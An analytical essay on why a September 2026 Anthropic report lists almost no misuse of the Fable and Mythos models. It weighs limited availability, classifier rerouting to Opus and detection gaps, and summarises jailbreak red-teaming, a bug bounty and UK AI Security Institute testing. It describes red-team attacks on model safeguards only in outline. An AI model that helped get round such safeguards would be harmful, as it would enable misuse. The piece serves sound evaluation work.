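Anthropic's September 2026 report contains only one case of misuse involving Fable or a Mythos model, an attempt at distillation. In its section on hacking, Anthropic says it found no malicious activity on either and notes that the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful work. Successful safeguards are one possible explanation for so few cases, but there are several others.

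Neither model had been widely available for long. Fable was open to the public for three days in June and then from July onwards, about a quarter of the nine months the report covers. An investigation that began in August might not have finished in time to be included. Mythos was available only to approved organisations, which should include very few criminals.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the report would contain 40 cases if every model had the same safeguards, spread across models in proportion to their use. If Fable was available for a quarter of the period and accounted for 5% of use during that time, the expected number of Fable cases is:

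40 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.5

The chance of seeing none is then e^(−0.5), or about 61%, if Fable's safeguards are no better than any other model's. If Fable accounted for 30% of use, the expected number would be three and the chance of seeing none only about 5%, so its absence would be much stronger evidence of better safeguards. Anthropic hasn't published Fable's share of use.

Fable's design may also hide some attempts at misuse. When a classifier flags a request, another Claude model answers it, at first Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. The records could therefore list an offender who chose Fable as an Opus user. The safeguard would have withheld Fable's greater abilities, but the offender would still have received whatever help Opus provided. Other offenders may never have tried Fable because they expected it to refuse. In both cases, Fable's safeguards would have succeeded without reducing misuse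 of Claude.

And Anthropic can report only what it detects, which may leave out the most skilled offenders.

Tests in which people try to misuse Fable provide better evidence. An outside partner sent Fable harmful hacking requests as single messages and found that it complied with none, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty, which invites outsiders to look for weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short initial trial. Anthropic has said that universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. To check whether it has achieved that, outsiders would need to know how many of the testers' successful attempts its monitoring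 detected, and how quickly.
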